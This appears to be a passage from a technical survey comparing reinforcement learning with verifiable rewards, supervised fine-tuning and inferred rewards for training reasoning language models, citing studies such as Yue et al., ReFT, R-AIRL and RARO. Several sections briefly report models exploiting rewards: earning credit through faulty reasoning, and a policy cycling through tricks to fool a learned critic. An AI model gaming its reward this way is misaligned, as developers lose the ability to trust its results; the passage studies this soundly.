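Even if demonstrations recorded the whole search, a model that learned to reproduce them exactly would solve problems only about as often as the people who wrote them. *DeepSeek-R1* raises this as a general objection to training on human reasoning, describing performance as "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars".

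Suppose demonstrators answer a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time. SFT stops changing the model once the model gives each answer as often as they do, so accuracy stays at 60%. Training on checked answers keeps favouring the correct ones until the model stops giving wrong ones.

This ceiling matters only to a model that has come near it, and early models were far below it. The human-written solutions in GSM8K rarely contained serious errors, but the smaller GPT-3 model fine-tuned on them answered only about a fifth of the test problems correctly.

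Even R1 had not passed the best human solvers in January 2025. It did better than 96.3% of participants on the competitive programming site Codeforces, but the remaining 3.7% could still have written demonstrations worth copying. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it scored below people with PhD-level qualifications who could use the web. The annotators a developer could hire in large numbers may well have been weaker than these experts. Still, the ceiling explains RLVR's early lead less well than it supports expecting more from RLVR in the long run.

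DeepSeek also suspected that human solutions limit a model's exploration, and results from its own models slightly support this. On problems from a 2024 Chinese national olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1%. R1, whose training began with demonstrations that people had helped rewrite in a conversational style, scored 78.8%. But R1 scored about two points higher on AIME, and its training differed in other ways, including a reward for keeping to one language.

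### When a copy beats the original

A model trained by imitation can outperform its demonstrators if their mistakes are scattered. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a demonstrator gets each one right 95% of the time, so about 60% of solutions are entirely correct. The correct move is the most common one at every step, so a model that learns these proportions and always takes the most likely step will get every solution right. Taking the most common final answer from many attempts has a similar effect.

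Neither method helps if most demonstrators make the same mistake or if none of them can solve the problem. A developer could also raise the ceiling by discarding wrong demonstrations, but that requires a way to check them.

A policy trained on an inferred reward can also outperform the demonstrators, as in the average-speed example and the T-REX experiments, though T-REX also needed the demonstrations to be ranked. The ceiling is therefore an argument against copying, but it counts against reward inference only where demonstrators share an error or a preference, such as the one for polished solutions.

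### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known program to do better without human examples is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Silver (2016) explains that this second stage adjusted the program towards winning games, "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) dropped the human games altogether. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and was given only the rules.

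AlphaGo Zero's neural network estimates how good each move in a position is and who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and it usually finds a stronger move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner of the game. The improved network makes the next searches stronger. The network therefore learns by imitation, but it imitates a search that improves along with it.

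To measure the effect of human data, the researchers trained a second network with the same architecture to predict expert moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. Professionals don't always play the best move, so a network can get better at playing while getting worse at predicting what they would do.

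After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Much of that margin came from a better network design, which the researchers found added about 1,200 Elo points. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it had the same algorithm and architecture but also used human games and hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11.

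Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch because even a game of random moves has a winner, which provides a reward from the start. A language model that wrote random tokens would almost never solve a competition problem, so RLVR has to start from a model pretrained on human text. We can't infer from AlphaGo Zero's success whether such a model can get beyond what it learned from that text.

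### Solutions written by the model itself

In *Beyond Human Data*, published nine months before OpenAI announced o1, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) compared human-written solutions with ones that a model wrote and a program checked. They used Google's PaLM 2 models and the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and they kept up to 10 that reached the right answer. They fine-tuned the original model on these, had the improved model write new solutions, and repeated the process. They did not follow STaR in showing the model the right answer to problems it had failed, because in early tests doing so produced many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning.

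Models trained this way clearly outperformed models fine-tuned on MATH's human solutions. The comparison was uneven because MATH has only one human solution per problem. The researchers therefore took about 5,000 problems that the model had solved at least once and compared training on the human solution to each with training on one correct model-written solution to each. The model-written solutions still gave better results.

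The human and model solutions all reached the right answers, so the result doesn't show that the human writers lacked skill. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. The comparison also left out the roughly 2,500 problems that the model had never solved, where it could have learned the most from a human solution.

Repeating the process soon brought little benefit. On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. On APPS, a set of programming problems with 2,342 training examples, a second round made the model worse, probably because it had begun to overfit. The gains were largest on problems the original model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time.

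### The price of a solution and the price of an answer

Expert data is "often expensive, unreliable, or simply unavailable", as Silver and colleagues put it. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the largest GPT-3 model would need about 750,000 written solutions to reach 80% on GSM8K, which contains only school-level math problems. If each solution took ten minutes to write, the full set would take 125,000 hours, or about 60 years of one person's full-time work.

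The alternative can be cheap, by DeepSeek's accounts. The R1-Zero run took 101,000 hours of processor time, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000, assuming a rent of $2 an hour. Creating the data for R1's supervised fine-tuning took 5,000 hours, or $10,000, which is a little over one cent for each of about 800,000 examples averaging more than 5,000 tokens. These figures cover only computing and exclude pretraining, preliminary experiments and the work of the people who edited and checked some of the examples. DeepSeek also reused part of the data from an earlier model.

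Producing a reference answer to a new problem takes no less work than producing a solution, because someone has to solve the problem either way. Reference answers save work because they can be reused. Exams and competitions have already supplied many questions with published answers, and any number of attempts can be checked against one answer. Singh and colleagues got significant gains from only 1,000 MATH questions.

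The cost of demonstrations is a weaker objection to reward inference. A developer with some solutions could infer a reward from them and use it to score any number of new attempts, even at questions with no stored answer. A shortage of demonstrations would therefore be a reason to use reward inference, if the inferred rewards were reliable.

Questions can also run short. People wrote most of the questions used in RLVR, and Singh and colleagues list the need to collect them as a limitation of their method. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removes the need for human-written questions on tasks that a computer can run. A single model proposes programming tasks and tries to solve them, and a code executor checks that each task is valid and each answer is right. The model earns reward for proposing tasks it can learn from, which discourages trivial or impossible ones. According to the paper, the resulting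 model did better at both coding and mathematics than models trained by RLVR on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. The method starts from an existing language model, so "zero data" describes only this stage of training.

### Does RLVR go beyond the base model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. Ordinary accuracy can't settle this, because a problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts looks almost the same as one it never solves. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, they sampled n answers to a problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that k answers drawn from the n would include a correct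 one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer in four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Its average accuracy is 5.5%. With 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its pass@256 is 96%. If RLVR raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers it on B to zero, average accuracy rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

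This pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives results on those problems and on 821 others from Omni-MATH.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
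| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Other tests gave similar results. With many attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30, and its RLVR-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed on four that the original model had solved and solved one that the original model hadn't. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding correct solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it fundamentally new ones.

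One proposed explanation is that language allows vastly more possible moves than Go, so a model must rely on pretraining to produce anything sensible. Attempts that stray far from what pretraining taught are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training makes them even less likely and keeps the model close to what it learned in pretraining.

The loss of coverage was less uniform than the conclusion suggests. After 150 training steps, all six reinforcement learning algorithms tested had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on 500 MATH problems, and three were slightly above it on the new Omni-MATH problems. The clear decline came with longer training on harder problems.

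### Lucky answers and other replies

With enough attempts, a model can hit the right answer by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To account for this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that looked guessable and read the correct responses to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had produced at least one sound chain of thought for five of the six problems they could judge clearly.

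However, one of the two responses printed as correct contains two arithmetic errors, which cancel to give the right answer, 73. The problem concerns 900 residents and four kinds of possession. The numbers of owners, 195, 367, 562 and 900, add up to 2,024, but the response gives 1,924. It later works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects mainly that base models can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. It counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this stricter measure, RLVR-trained models did better than their base models for every number of attempts. But lucky guesses can't explain why base models also caught up in programming, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

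Singh and colleagues had also found improvement at every number of attempts they tried. The improvement was usually largest for a single attempt, so it might have disappeared with more attempts than they tried. Their method also changed the model less than a long reinforcement learning run would, because each round of fine-tuning started again from the original model.

The tests by Yue and colleagues do not show what happens at larger scale. The 450 steps in the table, with 8 attempts per question, were a small fraction of R1-Zero's training. Raising the number of attempts to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Yue and colleagues say that much longer training might change the result.

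The Qwen model's improvement under random rewards partly supports their view. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have come from abilities the model already had. This conclusion can't be extended to all of RLVR, because correct rewards helped the same model more.

Even if RLVR only makes rare successes common, that is very useful. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts doesn't help much unless someone can pick out the one correct answer. Whether a solution was "already in" the base model also depends on how many attempts one allows. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that an astronomical number of random tokens would eventually include every correct proof.

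Their results are hardest to reconcile with the claim that demonstrations impose a ceiling and RLVR removes it. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. In this case, training on a stronger model's outputs extended what the smaller model could do, while RLVR on the same base model did not.

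### Problems just beyond the pretraining data

Researchers who disagree about whether RLVR expands a model's reasoning may be describing different tasks. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that current RLVR mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve. It also reports the opposing view of Liu and colleagues, who argue that this limit appears only in fields that pretraining covered well and that RLVR can expand reasoning considerably elsewhere.

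Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this idea by controlling all of the model's training data. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that each took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Then they applied GRPO with problems of various lengths. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

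On problems with up to 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points on harder problems. Pass@128 also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard worked less well.

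Another experiment kept the arithmetic the same but changed the setting, for example from a zoo to a school. When the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining examples, GRPO could not teach the model to solve long problems in that setting. At 1%, it could, even though those examples contained only the simplest problems. Zhang and colleagues infer that RLVR needs some relevant pretraining to build on, though very little can be enough.

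These models were tiny, and their new ability was combining familiar operations into longer chains, so the experiment doesn't show that RLVR can discover an unfamiliar mathematical idea. It does show that training can extend a model's range beyond that of its base model, and it suggests how. As the model improves, it occasionally solves problems that were previously out of reach, and a developer can train on those next. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a similar approach, on the grounds that models have the most to learn from problems where standard RLVR gives them no successful attempt to reinforce.

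RLVR thus removed the ceiling that worked solutions set during fine-tuning, but the model still has to start from what it learned in pretraining. R1-Zero could depart from hired annotators' methods, but its first successful attempts drew on the reasoning in its pretraining data.

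## Learning from one's own attempts, and why checking is easier than solving

Even if demonstrators made no mistakes, wrote out their whole search and could solve every problem, SFT would still train the model under different conditions from those in which people use it. During SFT, the model predicts each token after text that a demonstrator wrote. When it answers a question, it continues its own text, and one mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers. Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it has just written, which researchers call on-policy training, so the training covers the situations the model reaches.

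### Errors that compound

If a model makes an unrecoverable error on 0.1% of steps, it completes 100 steps without one about 90% of the time, 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps almost never.

Robotics researchers worked out the general problem long before reasoning models existed. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a policy π that makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations the expert reaches. If a task has T steps and each costs between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total cost J(π) satisfies

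J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps where a mistake could happen, and the other from the number of later steps it could spoil.

Some tasks are this bad. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which mistakes grow with the square of the length while ε is small. Tracking whether a running total is odd or even gives the same formula, because one slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip reverses it. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, a model makes one mistake on average if it is always given the correct previous answer, and about 284 if it is given its own.

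A better bound holds if ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Suppose that a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to length, but if mistakes can't be repaired, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before.

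Ross and colleagues' DAgger method aims for a low error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The learner trains on the expert's demonstrations and then attempts the task. The expert labels every situation the learner reached with the right action, the learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. This worked for a racing game and for Super Mario Bros. For competition mathematics, mathematicians would have to supply the next step for thousands of half-finished attempts, many of them hopeless, whereas a verifier only has to mark each finished attempt. A stronger model can sometimes replace the mathematicians, an approach called on-policy distillation.

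The quadratic bound probably exaggerates the danger for language models. It takes the error rate per step as given, but SFT can lower that rate with more data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses imitation with the same logarithmic objective that language models use, and bounds how much the learner's whole sequences differ from the expert's. When the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, this bound shrinks as demonstrations are added and doesn't include sequence length. Length can still matter indirectly if longer tasks require the learner to choose from a larger set of possible policies.

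Language models also differ from robots in how they can recover from mistakes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that learning to recover explains the value of on-policy training in models that can't backtrack. A model can't delete a token, but a reasoning model can write that a step was wrong and start again. If the model in the first example repaired nine in ten of its mistakes, it would get through 1,000 steps about 90% of the time instead of 37%.

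### The same questions with a different signal

In *ReFT*, Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in practice by keeping the training questions fixed and changing the signal. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the worked solutions, some in ordinary English and some as short Python programs. One group of models trained on these solutions with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for up to 40 passes. For GSM8K, the ReFT models had two passes of SFT and then switched to reinforcement learning with PPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong number and 0 for a response with no number.

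The experiments also included two forms of self-training, which apply SFT to the model's own correct attempts. The offline form collects these attempts once, near the start, while the online form keeps collecting new ones as the model changes. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for two models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Training method | Galactica, English | Galactica, Python | CodeLlama, English | CodeLlama, Python |
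|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 42.7% | 58.8% | 43.6% | 63.7% |
| Offline self-training | 42.6% | 60.7% | 45.1% | 68.0% |
| Online self-training | 47.8% | 62.9% | 44.7% | 67.9% |
| ReFT | 48.1% | 68.9% | 53.3% | 75.3% |

ReFT beat SFT by 5 to 12 points without any new questions or solutions. For Galactica in English, online self-training, which trains only on fresh correct attempts, achieved nearly all of that gain, but in the other three cases it fell short. Luong and colleagues credit the remaining difference partly to learning from wrong attempts, which self-training discards. But ReFT also penalised drift from the starting model, and when they removed that penalty in a test, accuracy fell to zero.

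Some of ReFT's advantage over SFT may come from variety, because ReFT could discover many solutions to each question while SFT was trained on only one. ReFT also trained for 300 passes, but more SFT probably wouldn't have helped, because the SFT model was already overfitting by about the fortieth pass.

Multiple-choice questions again let bad reasoning earn full reward. Asked for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm, one response calculated 172 but chose option C, the correct answer of 198. On the multiple-choice version of this dataset, ReFT barely improved on SFT for Galactica in English (both scores round to 58.1%). When the model had to give a number instead of choosing an option, ReFT led by 5 points.

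### Does SFT only memorise?

ReFT's test questions resembled its training questions, but in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the rules between training and testing. One task was to make 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model used compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

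Both methods started from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already received some SFT, and used the same amount of compute. The table shows results under the new rules. The card figures are the percentage of games solved, and the navigation figures are the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
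|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In the card game, most of the difference comes from the damage done by SFT, because reinforcement learning added only about 3 points. Reinforcement learning improved results more when the rules stayed the same and the images changed. Models trained on routes in New York rose from 16.7% to 77.8% in other cities with reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

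The model could also revise its answer after reading feedback from the verifier. Reinforcement learning with up to ten rounds of checking raised accuracy under the new card rule by 6 points, but with one round it raised accuracy by only half a point. Training on its own attempts was therefore not enough for the model to adapt to the new rule. Reinforcement learning also needed demonstrations here, because without the initial SFT the model wrote rambling answers from which the program could extract nothing to reward.

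*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) later challenged the conclusion about SFT, attributing most of the failure to training prompts that never varied. If the rule in every prompt is that a king counts as 10, a model can fit all the examples without using the rule. When the training data included chains of thought and varied instructions, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks.

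Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, find that the length of training matters too. When they trained models on long chains of thought, performance in other fields fell, then recovered and kept improving. Researchers who stopped training at the low point could conclude that SFT doesn't generalise. The gains also depended on good solutions and a capable base model, and the models became less safe as their reasoning improved.

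The amount of data may also have biased the comparison. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve tasks in other fields. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem scored lower, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When SFT used as many attempts, about 138,000 in all, it scored about as high. About 98,000 of those attempts had wrong answers, and including them helped.

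The best SFT data in that study gave better results than reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from the model that reinforcement learning had produced. SFT could pass on what that model had learned from a verifier, but this doesn't show that SFT could have done as well without one.

Some of the measured differences may also have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where random guessing among ten options scores about 10%, the base model scored 9.2% and one of the SFT models scored 1.1%. A score that far below chance suggests that the scoring program often couldn't find an answer in the response. If so, the reinforcement-learning model scored 45.7% partly because its answers were easier to extract.

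The claim that "SFT memorises" is therefore too strong in general. It is more accurate when the training data is narrow, such as one solution per question or a single fixed rule, as it was when developers relied on written solutions.

### Why a detour through a reward can help

Swamy and colleagues ask why on-policy training should help at all. They study human comparisons of responses, mainly summaries, but argue that similar reasoning applies to demonstrations and checked answers. A developer can use the comparisons to train the model directly to favour the preferred responses, or use them for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores the language model's own new responses. The second route uses no further human judgement, and by a basic theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information to it.

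Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes produce the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model can represent exactly the same preferences as the policy and training always finds the optimum.

They prove a related result for demonstrations. The reward-inference update raises the reward on expert answers and lowers it on the model's own. Suppose that the reward is simply the model's log-probability, and that the model gives two answers with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. A small shift of 0.01 towards the first raises its log-probability by about 0.01/0.2 and lowers the other's by about 0.01/0.8. Averaged over the model's own answers, the change is

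0.2 × (0.01/0.2) − 0.8 × (0.01/0.8) = 0.

The part of the update that uses the model's own answers cancels, which leaves ordinary SFT.

In their experiments, however, the longer route clearly won, even with the same comparisons, starting model and optimisation method. They tested several explanations.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that it is not the whole story |
|---|---|
| The model's own samples are more informative | Their scores come from a reward model trained on the original comparisons |
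| On-policy training limits drift more effectively | The advantage remained when both routes used the same penalty |
| On-policy training is an easier optimisation problem | Both routes used the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | On-policy training still helped when one model had written all the responses |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | They were also better on familiar ones, and this explanation doesn't say why |

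The explanation that has held up best is the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. Swamy and colleagues illustrate it with a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding the way from anywhere requires knowing the right direction at every point. If neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, a developer can train a good judge with too little data to teach the behaviour directly. Reinforcement learning then uses computing power to find behaviour that the judge scores highly. It considers only policies that are best under some simple reward, while direct training searches among all policies.

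If this explanation is right, the advantage of on-policy training should disappear when judging is no easier than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. On-policy training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 to 12 points in an experiment with summaries of normal length. The advantage also disappeared when the reward measured overlap with a stored human summary. To apply this reward, a judge would have to learn the stored summaries, and a model that had learned them could write them out.

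The prediction held in both cases, but two-word summaries may also leave less room for any method to improve. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. Their experiments didn't include mathematics.

Many mathematics problems are much easier to check than to solve. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding the factors by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions. RLVR benefits even more from this gap than the method for summaries, because the developer doesn't have to train a judge. If the training data contains worked solutions, it already includes the final answers, so answer matching adds only the rule that the final answer is what counts. ReFT's gains came from adding that rule to data that SFT had also used.

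Sampling also has a computational reason. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that the natural goal is to raise the probability of a correct final answer, which is the sum of the probabilities of every chain of thought that leads to it. No computer can add up that many chains, so training relies on estimates from samples. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time but has only a one-in-a-billion chance of writing the demonstrator's exact solution. SFT works directly on the probability of writing that solution and affects the probability of a correct answer only indirectly.

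### Longer answers and a wider lead

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, argue that the advantage of checked attempts grows as answers get longer. They do not assume that checking is easier to learn than solving. In their model, one developer trains on n correct expert solutions without a verifier. Another gets verdicts on n of the base model's own attempts but never sees an expert solution. Answers can be up to H tokens long.

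An answer earns nothing until it reaches a correct solution, then one point for every remaining token. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a solution at token 300 earns about 700 points, so speed counts as well as correctness. In the worst case, copying falls short of the best achievable reward by an amount that grows like H/√n. A simple method that uses a verifier falls short by at most about H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall from copying grows like √H, while the verifier method's stays roughly constant. When H and n are both 10,000, the shortfalls are 100 for copying and 1 for the verifier method, ignoring constants.

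The proof depends on two properties of the base model. First, its solutions to a given problem must earn very different rewards, for example because some are direct and others are roundabout. Copying works well when the solutions vary little, but it gets harder when a model has to learn from solutions that vary in ways that don't matter. Second, the base model must have a reasonable chance of doing somewhat better than its own average, so that the verifier can identify attempts worth reinforcing.

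Setlur and colleagues found both properties in the pretrained models they examined. In Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, copying did worse when the base model's solutions were more varied, and the verifier's advantage grew with the number of tokens allowed. They also compared s1, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long reasoning, with a method that samples several answers and uses a verifier to choose one. The sampling method did better at every token budget they tried, but it used the verifier while answering questions rather than in training.

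The theorem doesn't describe R1-Zero very closely, because DeepSeek didn't reward the model for finding solutions quickly. Setlur and colleagues note that some developers encourage shorter solutions by penalizing length or gradually raising the token limit.

### The same argument supports inferred rewards

Most of these arguments count against SFT on fixed demonstrations but not against IRL, which usually trains the model on its own attempts too.

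If anything, the generation-verification gap is an argument for inferring rewards. Swamy and colleagues trace it to Ng and Russell's original case for IRL, that a reward may be much simpler than the behaviour it produces and so easier to learn from demonstrations. For example, the rule "use each number once and make 24" is short even when the puzzle is hard. A developer who could infer that rule from worked solutions would get the benefits of on-policy training without writing a verifier.

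Setlur and colleagues' theorem gives IRL less support because the learned verifier it allows is trained on verdicts about which attempts are correct, and demonstrations alone don't include such verdicts. The advantages of training on one's own attempts therefore help explain why developers moved away from imitation, but not why they preferred a checked reward to an inferred one.

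## Inferred rewards compared directly with checked ones

Developers could have inferred a reward from their demonstrations and used it to train the model on its own attempts. Fanconi et al. and Cai et al. tried this on small instruction-following models with no specific training in reasoning, and trained the same models on checked answers for comparison. The inferred rewards usually gave better results than SFT, but checked answers gave the highest single-attempt accuracy every time. The inferred rewards needed several safeguards to achieve these results, because a learned reward can stop tracking correctness in ways that a fixed answer check does not.

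### Style as a shortcut

Both methods build on the adversarial approach of GAIL, which trains a judging network, or critic, only to distinguish demonstrated solutions from the model's own. Correctness is often not the best way to tell them apart.

Suppose that expert solutions are always correct and the model's are correct 25% of the time. On an equal mix of the two, a critic that labels correct solutions "expert" and incorrect ones "model" is right 87.5% of the time. If the experts write short sentences and the model writes numbered steps, a critic that uses only style could be right every time. Once the model's accuracy reaches 90%, the critic that uses correctness is right only 55% of the time, while style may work as well as before. Correctness therefore becomes less useful to the critic as the model improves.

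A reward for style can push the model away from right answers. In the earlier car question, 4 of the 16 attempts were correct. If the only two attempts that sound like the expert both give the wrong answer, 45, and the critic gives them 1 and the rest 0, GRPO assigns each of the two an advantage of +2.65. The other fourteen, including all four correct ones, get −0.38 each.

Fanconi and colleagues designed their method, R-AIRL, to remove this shortcut. The critic's positive examples are the expert's solutions and any model attempts that reach the same final answer. Its negative examples are attempts that reach a different answer and corrupted copies of expert solutions. For GSM8K, a program makes the corrupted copies by flipping an arithmetic sign, changing a number or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT writes plausible reasoning towards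 the wrong options. Both sets contain text in the model's style and in the expert's, so style alone is no longer enough to identify the label.

In a test with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, these labels, based on answer agreement, raised the trained model's accuracy to 56%, from 31% when the critic simply separated expert solutions from the model's. The correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding the corrupted solutions raised the correlation to 0.54 and weakened the reward's link with formatting, but hardly changed the model's accuracy.

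### Sparse and dense rewards in R-AIRL

The R-AIRL critic can score a solution at any token. The sparse version uses only the score at the last token, the interval version uses the score at every fifteenth token, and the dense version uses them all. R-AIRL then averages these scores over the whole attempt, compares that average with those of the other attempts in a group of eight, and gives every token in the attempt the same advantage. Even the dense version therefore gives no separate credit to a good step in a bad solution, although its additional scores could in principle show which step went wrong.

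The table gives single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, the test with up to ten answer options.

| Test and model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 50.6% | 43.8% | 53.5% |
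| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 53.5% | 55.1% | 57.1% |

On GSM8K, the sparse reward beat SFT by 14 to 16 points and came within about 3 points of checked answers. On MMLU-Pro, no version beat SFT by more than 2.5 points, and all three left Llama with a lower score than SFT did. Results were similar on a set of medical exam questions, with small gains for the two Qwen models and a loss for Llama. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but checked answers scored highest in all nine combinations of model and test.

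R-AIRL's large gains over SFT on GSM8K may partly reflect a weak baseline. The demonstrations are the short, human-written solutions from the original dataset, and the models had already learned to follow instructions and answer questions. In Li and colleagues' experiments, SFT on short solutions lowered a similar Qwen model's accuracy on MATH problems by 14 points. The main comparison for R-AIRL omits the models' scores before training, so it doesn't show how much of the lead over SFT comes from SFT making the models worse.

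The dense reward failed most clearly with Qwen2.5-7B, where it collapsed to 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes about individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. To keep training stable, they had already trained the critic alone for 250 steps before the model's training began, then updated it three times for each update to the model. They also trained the critic on stored examples from earlier batches.

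### RARO and the moving target

A verifier applies the same rule throughout training, but a critic has to keep learning as the model changes, so its reward for the same answer can change too. Cai and colleagues found that their model could exploit this by cycling through a fixed set of tricks. As the critic learned to catch one trick, it forgot how to catch others, and the model went back to those.

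The method, RARO, uses demonstrations that contain only an expert's answer to each question, without any reasoning. The model being trained, or policy, writes a chain of thought and then an answer. A critic sees the question and both answers, without being told which is the expert's. It reasons in writing, then picks one of the answers or declares a tie. The same language model serves as policy and critic, with different prompts, and GRPO trains it on both roles at once. For mathematical tasks, the rewards are as follows.

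| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

Once the policy matches the expert, a critic that has to choose a winner can only guess, which adds noise. The tie option reduces this noise. A guess earns the critic 0.5 on average and a tie earns 0.55, so the critic should choose a winner only when it is more than 55% sure. After about 150 training steps, it declared a tie about 70% of the time.

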